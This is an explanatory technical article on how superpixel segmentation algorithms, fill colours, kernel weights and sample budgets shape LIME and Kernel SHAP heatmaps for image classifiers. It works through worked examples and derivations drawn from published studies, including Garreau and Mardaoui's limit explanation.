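# How superpixel segmentation and sampling change LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers

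## How LIME and SHAP score the parts of an image

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. With images, the model is usually a *classifier*, which takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "lion" or "school bus". The explanation is a heatmap, a copy of the picture in which colour marks the regions that raised or lowered the probability of one label. LIME and several forms of SHAP need no access to the classifier's inner workings. They hide parts of the picture, run the altered copies through the classifier, and calculate from its outputs how much each part affected the probability.

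Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. A year later, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes its scores from cooperative game theory, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed LIME's many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?*. They report that 21,343 papers had cited the LIME paper by 21 January 2025, and they group the method's known problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Stability problems include explanations that shift after a small change to the input, a fresh draw of samples or just a repeated run. They add that a user who sees such a shift cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from the explanation method.

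Both methods can work on *segments*, also called superpixels. A segment is a group of pixels, usually connected and similar in colour, that the method shows or hides as one unit. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to a Python reimplementation of LIME, gives two reasons for not working on pixels directly. Even a thumbnail of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, too many to test one at a time. People also see shapes and objects in a picture, so a score for a single pixel would tell them little.

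An image's *segmentation* is its division into segments, together with the algorithm and settings that produced that division. Segmenting the image is the first step in the calculation, and every later number applies to a whole segment. If one segment contains half of a lion's face and some of the grass behind it, no later computation on that segmentation can separate the face from the grass.

### One photograph through LIME

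*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) opens with a photograph of a lion. The classifier is InceptionV3, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, and the output to explain is the probability it gives to "lion". The settings that follow are the defaults in version 0.2.0.1 of the lime package, the code that accompanies the original method. That version, dated 26 June 2020, is the newest release listed on piwheels' *lime* page.

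LIME first divides the photograph into segments with an algorithm called quickshift. Suppose it finds 72 segments, the number in Garreau and Mardaoui's illustration of the procedure. LIME then generates random *masks*, which are lists of 72 ones and zeros. A one keeps the corresponding segment visible, and a zero hides it. Each segment independently has probability 1/2 of staying visible, so most masks hide about half of the segments. The default *budget*, the number of images sent to the classifier for one explanation, is 1,000. LIME replaces the first mask with all ones, so the classifier receives the original photograph and 999 randomly altered versions. There are 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible masks, so one run tries only a tiny fraction of them.

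LIME hides a segment by painting over it with a *fill*, which by default is the segment's own mean colour. The user can choose a fixed colour, such as black, instead. The package's help text describes the default as the mean colour of the whole image, but the code averages each segment separately, as Garreau and Mardaoui also describe. Painting an almost uniform segment in its mean colour barely changes the image, so Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a segment can get a score near zero even though the classifier depends on it. Smaller segments tend to be more uniform, so the default fill hides less of what was in them, and it would hide nothing if each segment were a single pixel.

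The classifier processes the 1,000 images in batches of ten and returns a probability for every label for each image. LIME selects the five labels with the highest probabilities on the original photograph and fits a separate explanation for each, using the same masks and classifier outputs for all five.

Before fitting, LIME weights the samples so that altered images close to the original count for more. The weight of a mask is

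π = exp(−d² / (2ν²)),

where d is the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask of the original, and ν is the *kernel width*, 0.25 by default. The package's code takes the square root of exp(−d²/ν²), which is the same thing. For a mask that hides s out of K segments, the cosine distance works out as

d = 1 − √(1 − s/K).

A mask that hides one of the 72 segments therefore gets a weight of 0.9996. The weight falls to 0.87 when a mask hides a quarter of the segments, to 0.50 when it hides half and to 0.14 when it hides three quarters.

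This formula depends only on the number of hidden segments. If the lion's whole head is one segment, hiding it gives the same distance from the original image as hiding one tiny segment of sky. VisuaLIME therefore advises against the cosine distance when segments differ greatly in size, and recommends measuring the distance between the images themselves.

The last calculation fits a *surrogate model*, a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the mask. If yᵢ is the probability of "lion" for the i-th altered image, and zᵢⱼ is 1 or 0 according to whether segment j is visible in it, LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

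Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ².

This is weighted ridge regression. The second term shrinks the coefficients towards zero, with λ = 1 by default. Because 1,000 samples far outnumber the roughly 100 segments of a typical image, Garreau and Mardaoui set λ to zero in their analysis, which reduces the fit to weighted least squares. The coefficient βⱼ is the score of segment j.

That score is easiest to interpret when the kernel width is very large, so that all masks have equal weight. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, with enough samples, βⱼ then equals the average output with segment j visible minus the average output with it hidden. At the default width of 0.25, the score has a similar meaning, but images with fewer hidden segments get more weight.

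The display function highlights the five segments with the largest positive scores in green. On request, it also marks segments with negative scores in red. It applies both colours at full strength regardless of score, so the lowest-scoring highlighted segment looks the same as the highest. If the user requests five segments at the display step, the function shows the top five from a surrogate model fitted to all 72. If the user instead requests five when calling the explainer, it adds segments one at a time according to how much they improve the fit, then fits the surrogate model to those five alone, so the two heatmaps can differ.

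"LIME with default settings" also means different things in different libraries. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original package, uses 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 25. If the distance is still cosine, which never exceeds 1 here, a width of 25 gives every mask a weight above 0.999, so the weighting has almost no effect. The DEEL research project's library has its own version, with 150 samples, Euclidean distance, a kernel width of 45 and λ = 2. The general description of LIME in Knab and colleagues also uses Euclidean distance in the kernel, and omits the factor 2 in the denominator. Kernel widths from different implementations or papers can therefore be compared only after checking the distance and formula used in each.

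### How segmentation algorithms divide an image

The lime package segments images with scikit-image, an open-source Python library for image processing. The library's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* covers four methods: quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed. All four find regions of similar colour or the edges between them, but they differ in how much control the user has over the number of segments.

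**Quickshift**, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, treats each pixel as a point in five-dimensional space, with two dimensions for position and three for colour. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the scikit-image implementation. The algorithm first gives each pixel a density, which is high when many other pixels are close to it in position and colour. It then links each pixel to the nearest pixel of higher density and removes every link longer than a cut-off. Pixels that remain linked form a segment, which contains a density peak.

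The kernel_size setting is the scale at which the algorithm measures density, and max_dist is the cut-off for links. Raising either one gives fewer, larger segments. A third setting, ratio, controls how much colour counts relative to position. LIME uses 0.2, well below scikit-image's default of 1.0, so position counts for more and the segments are more compact.

None of these settings specifies the number of segments, and Garreau notes that it cannot be known in advance. He derives a rule of thumb from a slightly simplified version of the algorithm, applied to flat, evenly coloured areas with a little random noise. The expected number of density peaks grows in proportion to the area, and multiplying both kernel_size and max_dist by some factor divides the number of peaks by the square of that factor. On real photographs, the rule works well when max_dist is large. With no cut-off on the links,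 doubling kernel_size divided the number of segments by 3.7 to 3.8 on average across three sets of 500 to 748 photographs, close to the predicted 4. The rule works badly when max_dist is small. Doubling both settings from a kernel_size of 5 and a max_dist of 10 divided the number of segments by 8 on one set of photographs and by 14 and 16 on the others. LIME uses a kernel_size of 4 and a max_dist of 200, so the rule should work reasonably well for its users.

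Giving LIME a larger copy of an image can change the segmentation even if the settings stay the same. In one of Garreau's examples, quickshift finds 20 segments in a photograph at half its width and height, and 87 at full size with the same settings. Doubling kernel_size reduces the full-size count to 19.

Quickshift also tends to cut large flat areas into many pieces. With scikit-image's default settings, it split one fairly uniform rectangle in a test photograph into 56 segments. It follows sharp borders much more reliably. Garreau proves that when two flat regions differ enough in colour relative to kernel_size, the density rises away from the border on both sides, so links point away from the border and a segment is very unlikely to cross it.

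Quickshift is slightly random because it breaks ties randomly. The lime package draws a new seed for this on every run and passes it as `random_seed`. Current versions of scikit-image call the argument `rng`, and lime's wrapper silently drops any argument that the segmentation function does not list, so quickshift uses its default seed of 42. With current versions of both packages, the default segmentation of an image is therefore the same on every run, and differences between runs come from the masks.

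**SLIC** (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) uses the same five-dimensional space but starts from a number that the user chooses, n_segments. It spreads that many centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the closest centre in position and colour, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. A second setting, compactness, controls how much weight position has relative to colour. At high values the segments approach a regular pattern of squares, and at low values they follow colour edges and have ragged outlines. The final number of segments is close to n_segments but rarely equal to it, because the algorithm merges stray fragments into their neighbours.

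**Felzenszwalb's method**, from a 2004 paper by Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher, treats the image as a network of pixels. Each pixel connects to its neighbours, and each connection records the difference in colour between the two. The algorithm goes through the connections from the smallest difference to the largest. When a connection joins two separate regions, it merges them if the difference is small compared with the variation already inside each region. Raising the scale setting loosens this test, especially for small regions, and so gives fewer, larger segments. The user can also smooth the image beforehand (sigma) and set a minimum segment size (min_size), but there is no compactness setting. According to scikit-image, the user controls the number of segments only indirectly, through scale. Segment sizes vary widely within one image, so a plain wall can end up as one segment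 and a patterned curtain as dozens. The results are close to human perception, according to VisuaLIME's guide, but a badly chosen scale can give "an unintelligible maze".

**Compact watershed** works on a greyscale map of the image's edges, in which bright pixels mark a strong change. It treats the map as a landscape with the edges as ridges, and floods it from a set of starting points, called markers, until the pools meet. Each pool becomes a segment, so the number of markers sets the number of segments. A compactness setting makes it harder for water to reach pixels far from its marker, which gives the segments more regular shapes.

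The simplest segmentation is a grid of equal squares. The user sets the exact number of cells, and every image of the same size gets the same cells. A cell on the outline of the lion will usually contain both lion and background, which the other methods try to avoid. An advantage of the grid is that the picture's content can't affect the shapes of the regions in the heatmap.

scikit-image ran its four methods on one photograph, a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins at half its original width and height, with the results below.

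| Method | Main settings | Can the user set the number of segments? | Segments in the portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel_size, max_dist, ratio | No | 695 |
| Felzenszwalb | scale, sigma, min_size | No | 194 |
| SLIC | n_segments, compactness | Yes, approximately | 196 (250 requested) |
| Compact watershed | markers, compactness | Yes, closely | 256 (250 requested) |
| Plain grid | rows and columns | Yes, exactly | not in the comparison |

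The quickshift figure depends on the settings in that example (a kernel_size of 3 and a max_dist of 6), and LIME's own settings would give far fewer segments. The difference in segment counts matters when comparing heatmaps because the surrogate model has one coefficient per segment. With its 1,000 samples, LIME would have about five samples per coefficient for 194 segments but fewer than two for 695.

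### The Shapley value

SHAP starts from a definition of what a score should be, whereas LIME's scores are simply whatever its procedure produces. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide their joint earnings when some members contribute more alongside certain others than alone. He proposed adding the members one at a time, crediting each with the increase in earnings when they join, and averaging that credit over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the members are the image segments and the earnings are the classifier's output.

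Write v(S) for the output when the segments in the set S are visible and the fill covers all the others. With K segments in total, the Shapley value of segment j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The second bracket is what j adds when the segments in S are already visible. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those segments come before j.

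Two segments are enough to see it work. Divide the lion photograph into the animal (A) and the background (B), and suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "lion" these probabilities:

| Visible segments | Probability of "lion" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

A and B can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 0.50, and B then adds 0.30. If B comes first, it adds 0.10, and A then raises the output from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. The Shapley value of A is the average of 0.50 and 0.70, which is 0.60, and that of B is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, which is 0.20. The background alone is weak evidence for a lion, but it raises the output more once the animal is visible, and averaging splits this extra gain evenly between the two.

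The scores add up to 0.80, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full picture and the fully hidden one. The scores add up to this difference for any number of segments. A segment that never changes the output gets zero, and two segments that always have the same effect get equal scores. When two classifiers' outputs are added together, each segment's scores add as well. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with all of these properties, which is the main argument for preferring it to other ways of dividing credit. But the guarantee applies to a given set of segments and a given fill. Both affect v, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose them.

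LIME would give these two segments the same scores as the Shapley value if it tried all four masks and weighted them equally. The average output is 0.75 with A visible and 0.15 with A hidden, so A's score is the difference, 0.60. With three or more segments, the two methods generally give different scores. LIME's coin tosses make every mask equally likely, so sets of middling size dominate the average because they are by far the most numerous. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each size of S, from the empty set to the set of all segments except j.

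### Kernel SHAP: the Shapley value from a regression

The formula calls for the output on every possible set of segments, and 72 segments have more than 10²¹ of those. *Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, avoids the full sum by turning the problem into a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. The surrogate model has the same form, with one coefficient per segment. But the weight of a mask that shows s of the K segments is now

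w(s) = (K − 1) / [ C(K, s) · s · (K − s) ],

where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments out of K. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, all masks included and no ridge penalty, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

For s = 0 and s = K the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate model must match the classifier perfectly on the fully hidden image and on the original, and the regression may only adjust what is left. In the example above, the intercept has to be 0.10 and the two coefficients have to add up to 0.80. The remaining masks show A alone or B alone, each with weight 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = 1/2. The regression therefore looks for the values that minimise

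½ (0.60 − 0.10 − φ_A)² + ½ (0.20 − 0.10 − φ_B)², with φ_A + φ_B = 0.80.

Replacing φ_B with 0.80 − φ_A turns the two errors into 0.50 − φ_A and φ_A − 0.70. The sum of their squares is smallest at φ_A = 0.60, halfway between 0.50 and 0.70, so φ_B is 0.20. These are the Shapley values from before.

LIME's weight falls steadily as a mask hides more segments. The Kernel SHAP weight is high when a mask hides very few segments or nearly all of them, and lowest when it hides about half. With 72 segments, the masks that show exactly one segment have a combined weight of 1, as do the masks that hide exactly one. The masks that show exactly 36 have a combined weight of only about 0.055, although there are about 4 × 10²⁰ of them. Kernel SHAP therefore gives an almost empty picture the same weight as an almost complete one, whereas LIME gives it very little weight and rarely samples it.

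Kernel SHAP cannot try every mask either with a realistic budget of model evaluations. Lundberg's shap package starts with the masks that show or hide the fewest segments, covers as many of these as the budget allows, and samples the rest at random. The resulting Shapley values are estimates, and they vary from run to run when the budget is small.

### Which SHAP heatmaps depend on segments

A figure labeled "SHAP" may come from any of several algorithms. Kernel SHAP scores whatever features the user supplies and has no segmentation step of its own. For images, those features are normally segments from SLIC or one of the other methods above, and the user also supplies the fill that replaces hidden segments. The same is true of SHAP's permutation and sampling explainers, which estimate Shapley values by adding or removing features in random orders. The Partition Explainer, which the shap package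 usually uses for image classifiers it can only query, builds its own hierarchy of rectangular regions and hides those.

Deep SHAP and the Gradient Explainer pass information backwards through the layers of a neural network, so they need access to its internals. They score every colour channel of every pixel without using segments, so changing the segmentation cannot affect their heatmaps. They do depend on a choice of reference images, which plays a role similar to the fill. Readers can often recognise these heatmaps by their fine speckle of coloured pixels. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the Partition Explainer score whole regions, so their heatmaps have patches of uniform colour with visible borders and can change with the choice of regions.

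### Measuring agreement and quality

Two heatmaps can be compared with *Spearman correlation* or *Jaccard overlap*. Spearman correlation measures how closely the two explanations agree on the order of the segments when sorted by score. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a complete reversal. It uses the whole ranking, including the many segments with scores near zero whose order may be mostly noise. Jaccard overlap uses only the selected segments that a user would see. It divides the number of segments that two selections share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two top-five lists that share three segments contain seven different segments in total, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Both measures require the two explanations to use the same segments, so comparing explanations across different segmentations first requires spreading the scores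 over the pixels.

*R²* measures how well LIME's surrogate model predicts the classifier's outputs on the altered images, which is called local fidelity. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The lime package reports an R² with each explanation, but calculates it on the same samples it used for the fit, which inflates the value. Even if the outputs were unrelated to the masks, an ordinary regression on 1,000 equally weighted samples would reach an R² of about 0.07 with 72 coefficients and about 0.70 with 695.

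The remaining measures run the classifier again on altered images. A *deletion test* hides regions of the image from highest score to lowest and tracks the output, which falls quickly if the ranking is good. An *insertion test* starts from a hidden or blurred image and reveals the most important regions first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The usual summary of either test is the area under the output curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. *Symmetric Relevance Gain* (SRG) runs the deletion test in both directions. It is the average output when the least important pixels are hidden first minus the average output when the most important are hidden first, so a higher value is better and a random ranking scores about zero. All of these tests must fill the hidden regions with something, and the choice of fill can affect the test result as well as the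 explanation being tested.

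## Theory: how LIME scores change when segments are split or merged

A LIME score describes one segment in one segmentation. Part of how that score changes when the segments change can be derived from LIME's formulas. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a given image, classifier, fill and segmentation, the scores converge to fixed values as the number of altered images grows. These limits contain no sampling noise, so if two segmentations of the same image have different limits, using more altered images will not make their heatmaps match.

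### The limit explanation

When the kernel width is very large, the limit score of segment j is

βⱼ = 2 (E[f | segment j shown] − E[f]).

Here f is the classifier's output for the chosen label, E[f] is its average over all masks, and E[f | segment j shown] is its average over the masks that leave segment j visible. Half of all masks show the segment, so the score equals the average output with the segment visible minus the average with it hidden.

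Game theorists call this quantity the *Banzhaf value*. It is the change in output when segment j appears, averaged with equal weight over every combination of the other segments. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that LIME's regression produces Banzhaf values when all masks have the same weight, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) includes a proof that the fit over all masks matches them exactly.

The formula is still a good approximation at LIME's default width of 0.25, although that width is not large. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares LIME's regression with the Banzhaf value numerically and finds almost no difference at the default widths for 10 to 25 features. The paper uses a slightly wider image kernel than the lime package does, but the conclusion also holds for the package's own kernel and the 72 segments of the earlier example. About 95% of random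 masks hide between 28 and 44 of the 72 segments, with weights between 0.32 and 0.68. The weighting has roughly the same effect as leaving each segment visible with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50.

So the limit mostly describes how the classifier responds to images with about half of their segments missing. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that if hiding half of the segments already makes the classifier's output nearly constant, the regression has almost no variation to fit.

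### When the classifier needs several segments at once

The simplest classifier that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse is a *shape detector* for greyscale images. It outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set, the shape, is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for the original image, the shape extends over p segments, and hidden segments are filled with black. Hiding any one of these p segments then changes the output to 0.

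The score of each one follows from the limit formula. With segment j hidden, the output is always 0. With segment j visible, the output is 1 only if the other p − 1 segments are visible too, and each of them is visible with probability 1/2. The difference between the two averages is therefore

βⱼ = 1/2^(p−1).

Segments that contain no part of the shape score zero. The table shows the effect of cutting the same shape into more pieces. The last two columns also follow from the limit formula. The detector's true output on the original image is 1 in every row.

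| Segments containing part of the shape (p) | Score of each | Sum of the scores | Surrogate model's prediction for the original image | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Each extra piece halves the LIME scores, and from the third piece on, their sum also shrinks. Shapley values would give each of the p pieces a score of 1/p, so the scores would still sum to 1. The surrogate model also fits less well, because a linear model cannot represent a response that occurs only when all the pieces are present.

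Garreau and Mardaoui checked the rule on a handwritten digit. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 altered images, the default ridge penalty and a black fill, and the scores matched the predicted values.

They also note that the score halves even if only a tiny part of the shape falls into a second segment. If a segment border moves by one pixel and cuts off the tip of the shape, the main segment's score drops from 1 to 0.5 and the score of the segment with the tip rises from 0 to 0.5, so the heatmap gives both the same colour. This happens because the detector needs every pixel of the shape. If hiding the tip lowered the output only from 1 to 0.9, and hiding the main part still lowered it to 0, the limit formula would give 0.95 to the main segment and 0.05 to the one with the tip. A small part of the shape gets a large share of the score only if the classifier's output depends heavily on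 it.

Halving can also change which segment ranks first. If a classifier's output is the sum of two parts, each segment's limit score in LIME is the sum of its scores for the parts. For example, a classifier might add 0.5 to the probability of "dog" when it detects a complete face and 0.2 when it detects a ball. The ball lies in a single segment, which always scores 0.2. If the face is also a single segment, it scores 0.5 and ranks first. If the face is split into two segments, each scores 0.25, still more than the ball. If it is split into three, each scores 0.125, and the ball ranks first in the heatmap even though the classifier still relies more on the face.

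### When any one segment is enough

Now take the opposite kind of classifier, which outputs 1 if at least one of p segments is visible. A large animal with distinctive fur could come close to this, if any patch of the fur is enough for the classifier to recognise it. With segment j visible, the output is always 1. With it hidden, the output is 0 only if the other p − 1 segments are hidden too, which has probability 1/2^(p−1), so the average is 1 − 1/2^(p−1). The difference is again

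βⱼ = 1/2^(p−1).

LIME gives segment j the same score in both cases because j affects the output in only one arrangement of the other p − 1 segments: all visible if the classifier requires all p segments, or all hidden if any one segment is enough. Either arrangement is rare when p is large.

A large object cut into many segments can therefore score close to zero everywhere. If it covers 20 segments, each scores 1/2¹⁹, or about two millionths. The usual sample of 1,000 images, made up of the original and 999 random masks, is too small to detect a score that low. The chance that any of the masks shows all 20 segments is about 1 in 1,000, as is the chance that any hides all 20. If one segment is enough for the classifier to return 1, it almost certainly returns 1 for every image, and LIME gives every segment a score of zero. If all 20 are necessary, it almost certainly returns 1 for the original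 and 0 for the rest. In both cases LIME would get the same outputs wherever the 20 segments were, so the heatmap contains no information about their location.

These are the two extremes of a classifier that needs at least k of the p segments. The same argument gives each segment a score of C(p−1, k−1)/2^(p−1), where C counts combinations as before. With five segments of which any three suffice, each scores 6/16, or 0.375, six times as much as in either extreme case. The scores are higher because LIME's sampling hides about half of the segments, leaving about as many visible as this classifier needs. The scores therefore depend on how the classifier combines the segments as well as on how finely the segmentation cuts the object.

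Changing the sampling does not solve both extreme cases at once. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) replaces LIME's weighting with random masks that leave more of the image visible. If each segment stays visible with probability q and all masks have equal weight, each segment's score is q^(p−1) when the classifier needs all p segments and (1−q)^(p−1) when any one is enough. For five segments, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the first score from 0.06 to 0.66 but lowers the second from 0.06 to 0.0001. As q approaches 1, LIME becomes a *leave-one-out* test, which hides one segment at a time and records the drop in output. This test gives each segment a score of 1 when all are needed, however many there are, and 0 when there are two or more and any one is enough.

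### Merging two segments

With a fixed fill, the limit formula leads to a simple rule for merging that holds for any classifier. Take two segments, j and k. Let a₁₁ be the average output with both visible, a₁₀ with only j visible, a₀₁ with only k visible and a₀₀ with both hidden, in each case averaging over all combinations of the other segments. The two scores are

βⱼ = ½ [(a₁₁ − a₀₁) + (a₁₀ − a₀₀)]

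βₖ = ½ [(a₁₁ − a₁₀) + (a₀₁ − a₀₀)].

When the two segments' scores are added, a₁₀ and a₀₁ cancel and the sum is a₁₁ − a₀₀. This is the score of the merged segment, because that segment is always either completely visible or completely hidden. Merging two segments therefore adds their scores, and splitting a segment divides its score between the pieces.

However, the scores of the other segments can change. Suppose a detector responds only when a lion's head, mane and body are all visible, and each part is a separate segment. All three score 0.25. Merging the head and mane gives a segment with a score of 0.5, consistent with the rule, but the body's score also rises from 0.25 to 0.5 because the body now needs only one other segment to be visible instead of two.

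Large segments have an advantage in LIME's display because it ranks segments by total score, without adjusting for area, and a large segment combines the scores of everything inside it. For example, if Felzenszwalb's method leaves a plain wall as one segment but splits a patterned curtain into several, the wall can outrank each piece of the curtain even when the curtain as a whole matters more.

### Linear classifiers

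The rule for merging has no side effects on other segments if the classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let xᵤ be the value of pixel u, wᵤ its weight and rᵤ the value that the fill puts in its place. Hiding segment j then changes the output by the same amount whatever else is hidden, and Garreau and Mardaoui show that its limit score is

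βⱼ = Σ wᵤ (xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in segment j.

The kernel width does not appear in this formula, so it has no effect on the scores. For the tabular version of LIME, however, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Explaining the Explainer* that a poor choice of width can make important features disappear from the explanation, even for a linear model.

LIME's scores depend on both the segmentation and the fill, as a small example shows. Four pixels in a square have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, clockwise from the top left, and the model gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the same order. The output is the weighted sum, 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 3.2 = 6.0.

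| Segments | Scores with black fill | Scores with mean-colour fill |
|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Top half, bottom half | 1.0, 5.0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Left half, right half | 3.4, 2.6 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Four single pixels | 0.2, 0.8, 1.8, 3.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With a black fill (r = 0), the scores add up to 6.0 however the image is cut. The bottom half gets most of this total because it contains the brighter pixels and the larger weights.

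LIME's default fill replaces each pixel with its segment's mean, which is 0.5 for the whole square. The square's score is 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × (−0.1) + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.0. After the horizontal cut, the top half has a mean of 0.3 and the bottom half a mean of 0.7. The top scores 1 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the bottom 3 × (−0.1) + 4 × 0.1 = 0.1. The cut lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.2 and removes the fivefold difference between the halves.

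This happens because the segmentation now determines the fill as well as the regions. Each new segment has its own mean, which is usually closer to its pixels than the larger segment's mean was, so hiding it changes the picture less. The vertical cut avoids this because both halves happen to have the same mean as the whole square, 0.5, so the fill doesn't change and the total stays at 1.0. Segmentation algorithms that group similar colours tend to produce the horizontal cut, which loses most of the score. With single-pixel segments, every score is zero because each fill is identical to the pixel it replaces.

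Mean-colour fill can hide the importance of large segments too. If all pixels in a segment have the same weight, their differences from the mean cancel and the segment's score is zero. A classifier that measures the total brightness of a region would therefore get a blank heatmap under any segmentation in which no segment crosses the region's boundary, however much weight it gave to brightness.

The shape detector has a similar problem. Suppose it detects a white stroke on a black background with a threshold of 0.5. In a loose segment where the stroke covers 30% of the area, the mean is 0.3, so hiding the segment switches the detector off. In a tighter segment where the stroke covers 60%, the mean is 0.6, so the detector still fires when the segment is hidden, and the segment scores zero. Here a segmentation that follows the object more closely gives a worse explanation.

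*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows how large the effect can be on a real photograph of a husky. The classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% on the original. With all segments but one hidden, the probability was still 77% when each hidden segment was filled with its mean colour, but only 9% when the hidden segments were black. This is partly because neighbouring segments have different mean colours, so the dog's outlines remain visible under mean-colour fill.

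It is not clear how common such images are. In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves looked through 5,500 ImageNet test photographs for cases where the filled version resembled the original, and picked out about 100 that seemed likely to cause problems. Chaves was searching by eye for striking examples, so the count does not give a failure rate.

A fixed colour also has a drawback, because hiding a black region with black changes nothing. When Garreau and Mardaoui tested the linear formula on a handwritten digit, one segment scored zero although the classifier had large weights there, because all its pixels were already black. But a fixed colour stays the same when the segmentation changes, which makes comparisons between segmentations easier to interpret.

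### How many samples are enough?

The proof that LIME's scores settle on a limit comes with a sample size that guarantees it. For K segments and kernel width ν, this number grows as

K⁷ e^(4/ν²),

multiplied by a constant, a slowly growing logarithm and 1/ε², where ε is the permitted distance between the estimated scores and their limit. Doubling the number of segments multiplies the K⁷ term by 128.

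At LIME's default width of ν = 0.25, e^(4/ν²) is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. With the full constants from Garreau and Mardaoui's appendix, 72 segments, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10⁵⁰ altered images. Only 4.7 × 10²¹ different masks exist for 72 segments, so the bound is useless for choosing how many altered images to use.

Much of the excess arises because the proof allows for every mask having as little weight as the one that hides the whole picture. That weight is 0.0003 at the default width, whereas a typical mask has about 0.5. The bound also guarantees convergence only above a certain sample size, without ruling it out below that size. The shape-detector scores on the handwritten digit were already close to their limits with 1,000 images. Repeated runs would be needed to measure how much noise remains on photographs at realistic sample sizes.

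The bound also leaves out LIME's ridge penalty, but with the package's defaults the penalty shrinks the scores by only about 1%.

Tan and colleagues derive an even larger bound, which includes the penalty. They argue that LIME's sample weights are so small that the penalty dominates the fit and drives the scores towards zero. However, their formula calculates each weight from the number of hidden segments, while the lime package uses cosine distance. At a kernel width of 0.25, a mask that hides 10 of 20 segments gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ in their formula and 0.50 in the package. Their argument is a good reason to avoid using a narrow kernel with a distance based on the number of hidden segments, but it does not describe the package's default kernel.

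### From simple classifiers to deep networks

The limit formula applies to any classifier with bounded outputs, including deep networks, but the explicit results for p segments and for weighted pixels need a classifier simple enough to write as a formula. To test how well the linear result holds for nonlinear classifiers, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with *integrated gradients*, a 2017 method that scores individual pixels using a network's internals.

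A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated gradients averages these responses along a straight path from the original image to the filled one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's original value and its fill value. Adding up the results within a segment gives a score that can be compared with LIME's. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the pixel's weight, and the two scores are identical in the limit.

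The comparison used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has tiny colour pictures in ten categories, and 1,000 from the ImageNet challenge, which has ordinary photographs. For each image, it measured the Jaccard overlap between the top five segments from LIME and the top five from summed integrated gradients.

| Network | Images | Top-five Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
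| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

For the one-layer network, the two methods almost always select the same segments. For the ImageNet networks, they share about 2.5 to 3 segments out of five, far more than chance, which would give an overlap of about 0.05 with an average of 60 segments per image. The scores differ considerably even where the selected segments agree.

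The linear formula therefore roughly predicts which segments LIME will select in a photograph, but it predicts their scores poorly. Some of the disagreement must come from interactions, where the effect of one segment depends on which others are visible. Some probably comes from LIME's random masks, since two LIME runs on the same photograph can also select different segments. The comparison does not separate these causes. It also does not work for classifiers such as random forests, whose output changes in steps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere.

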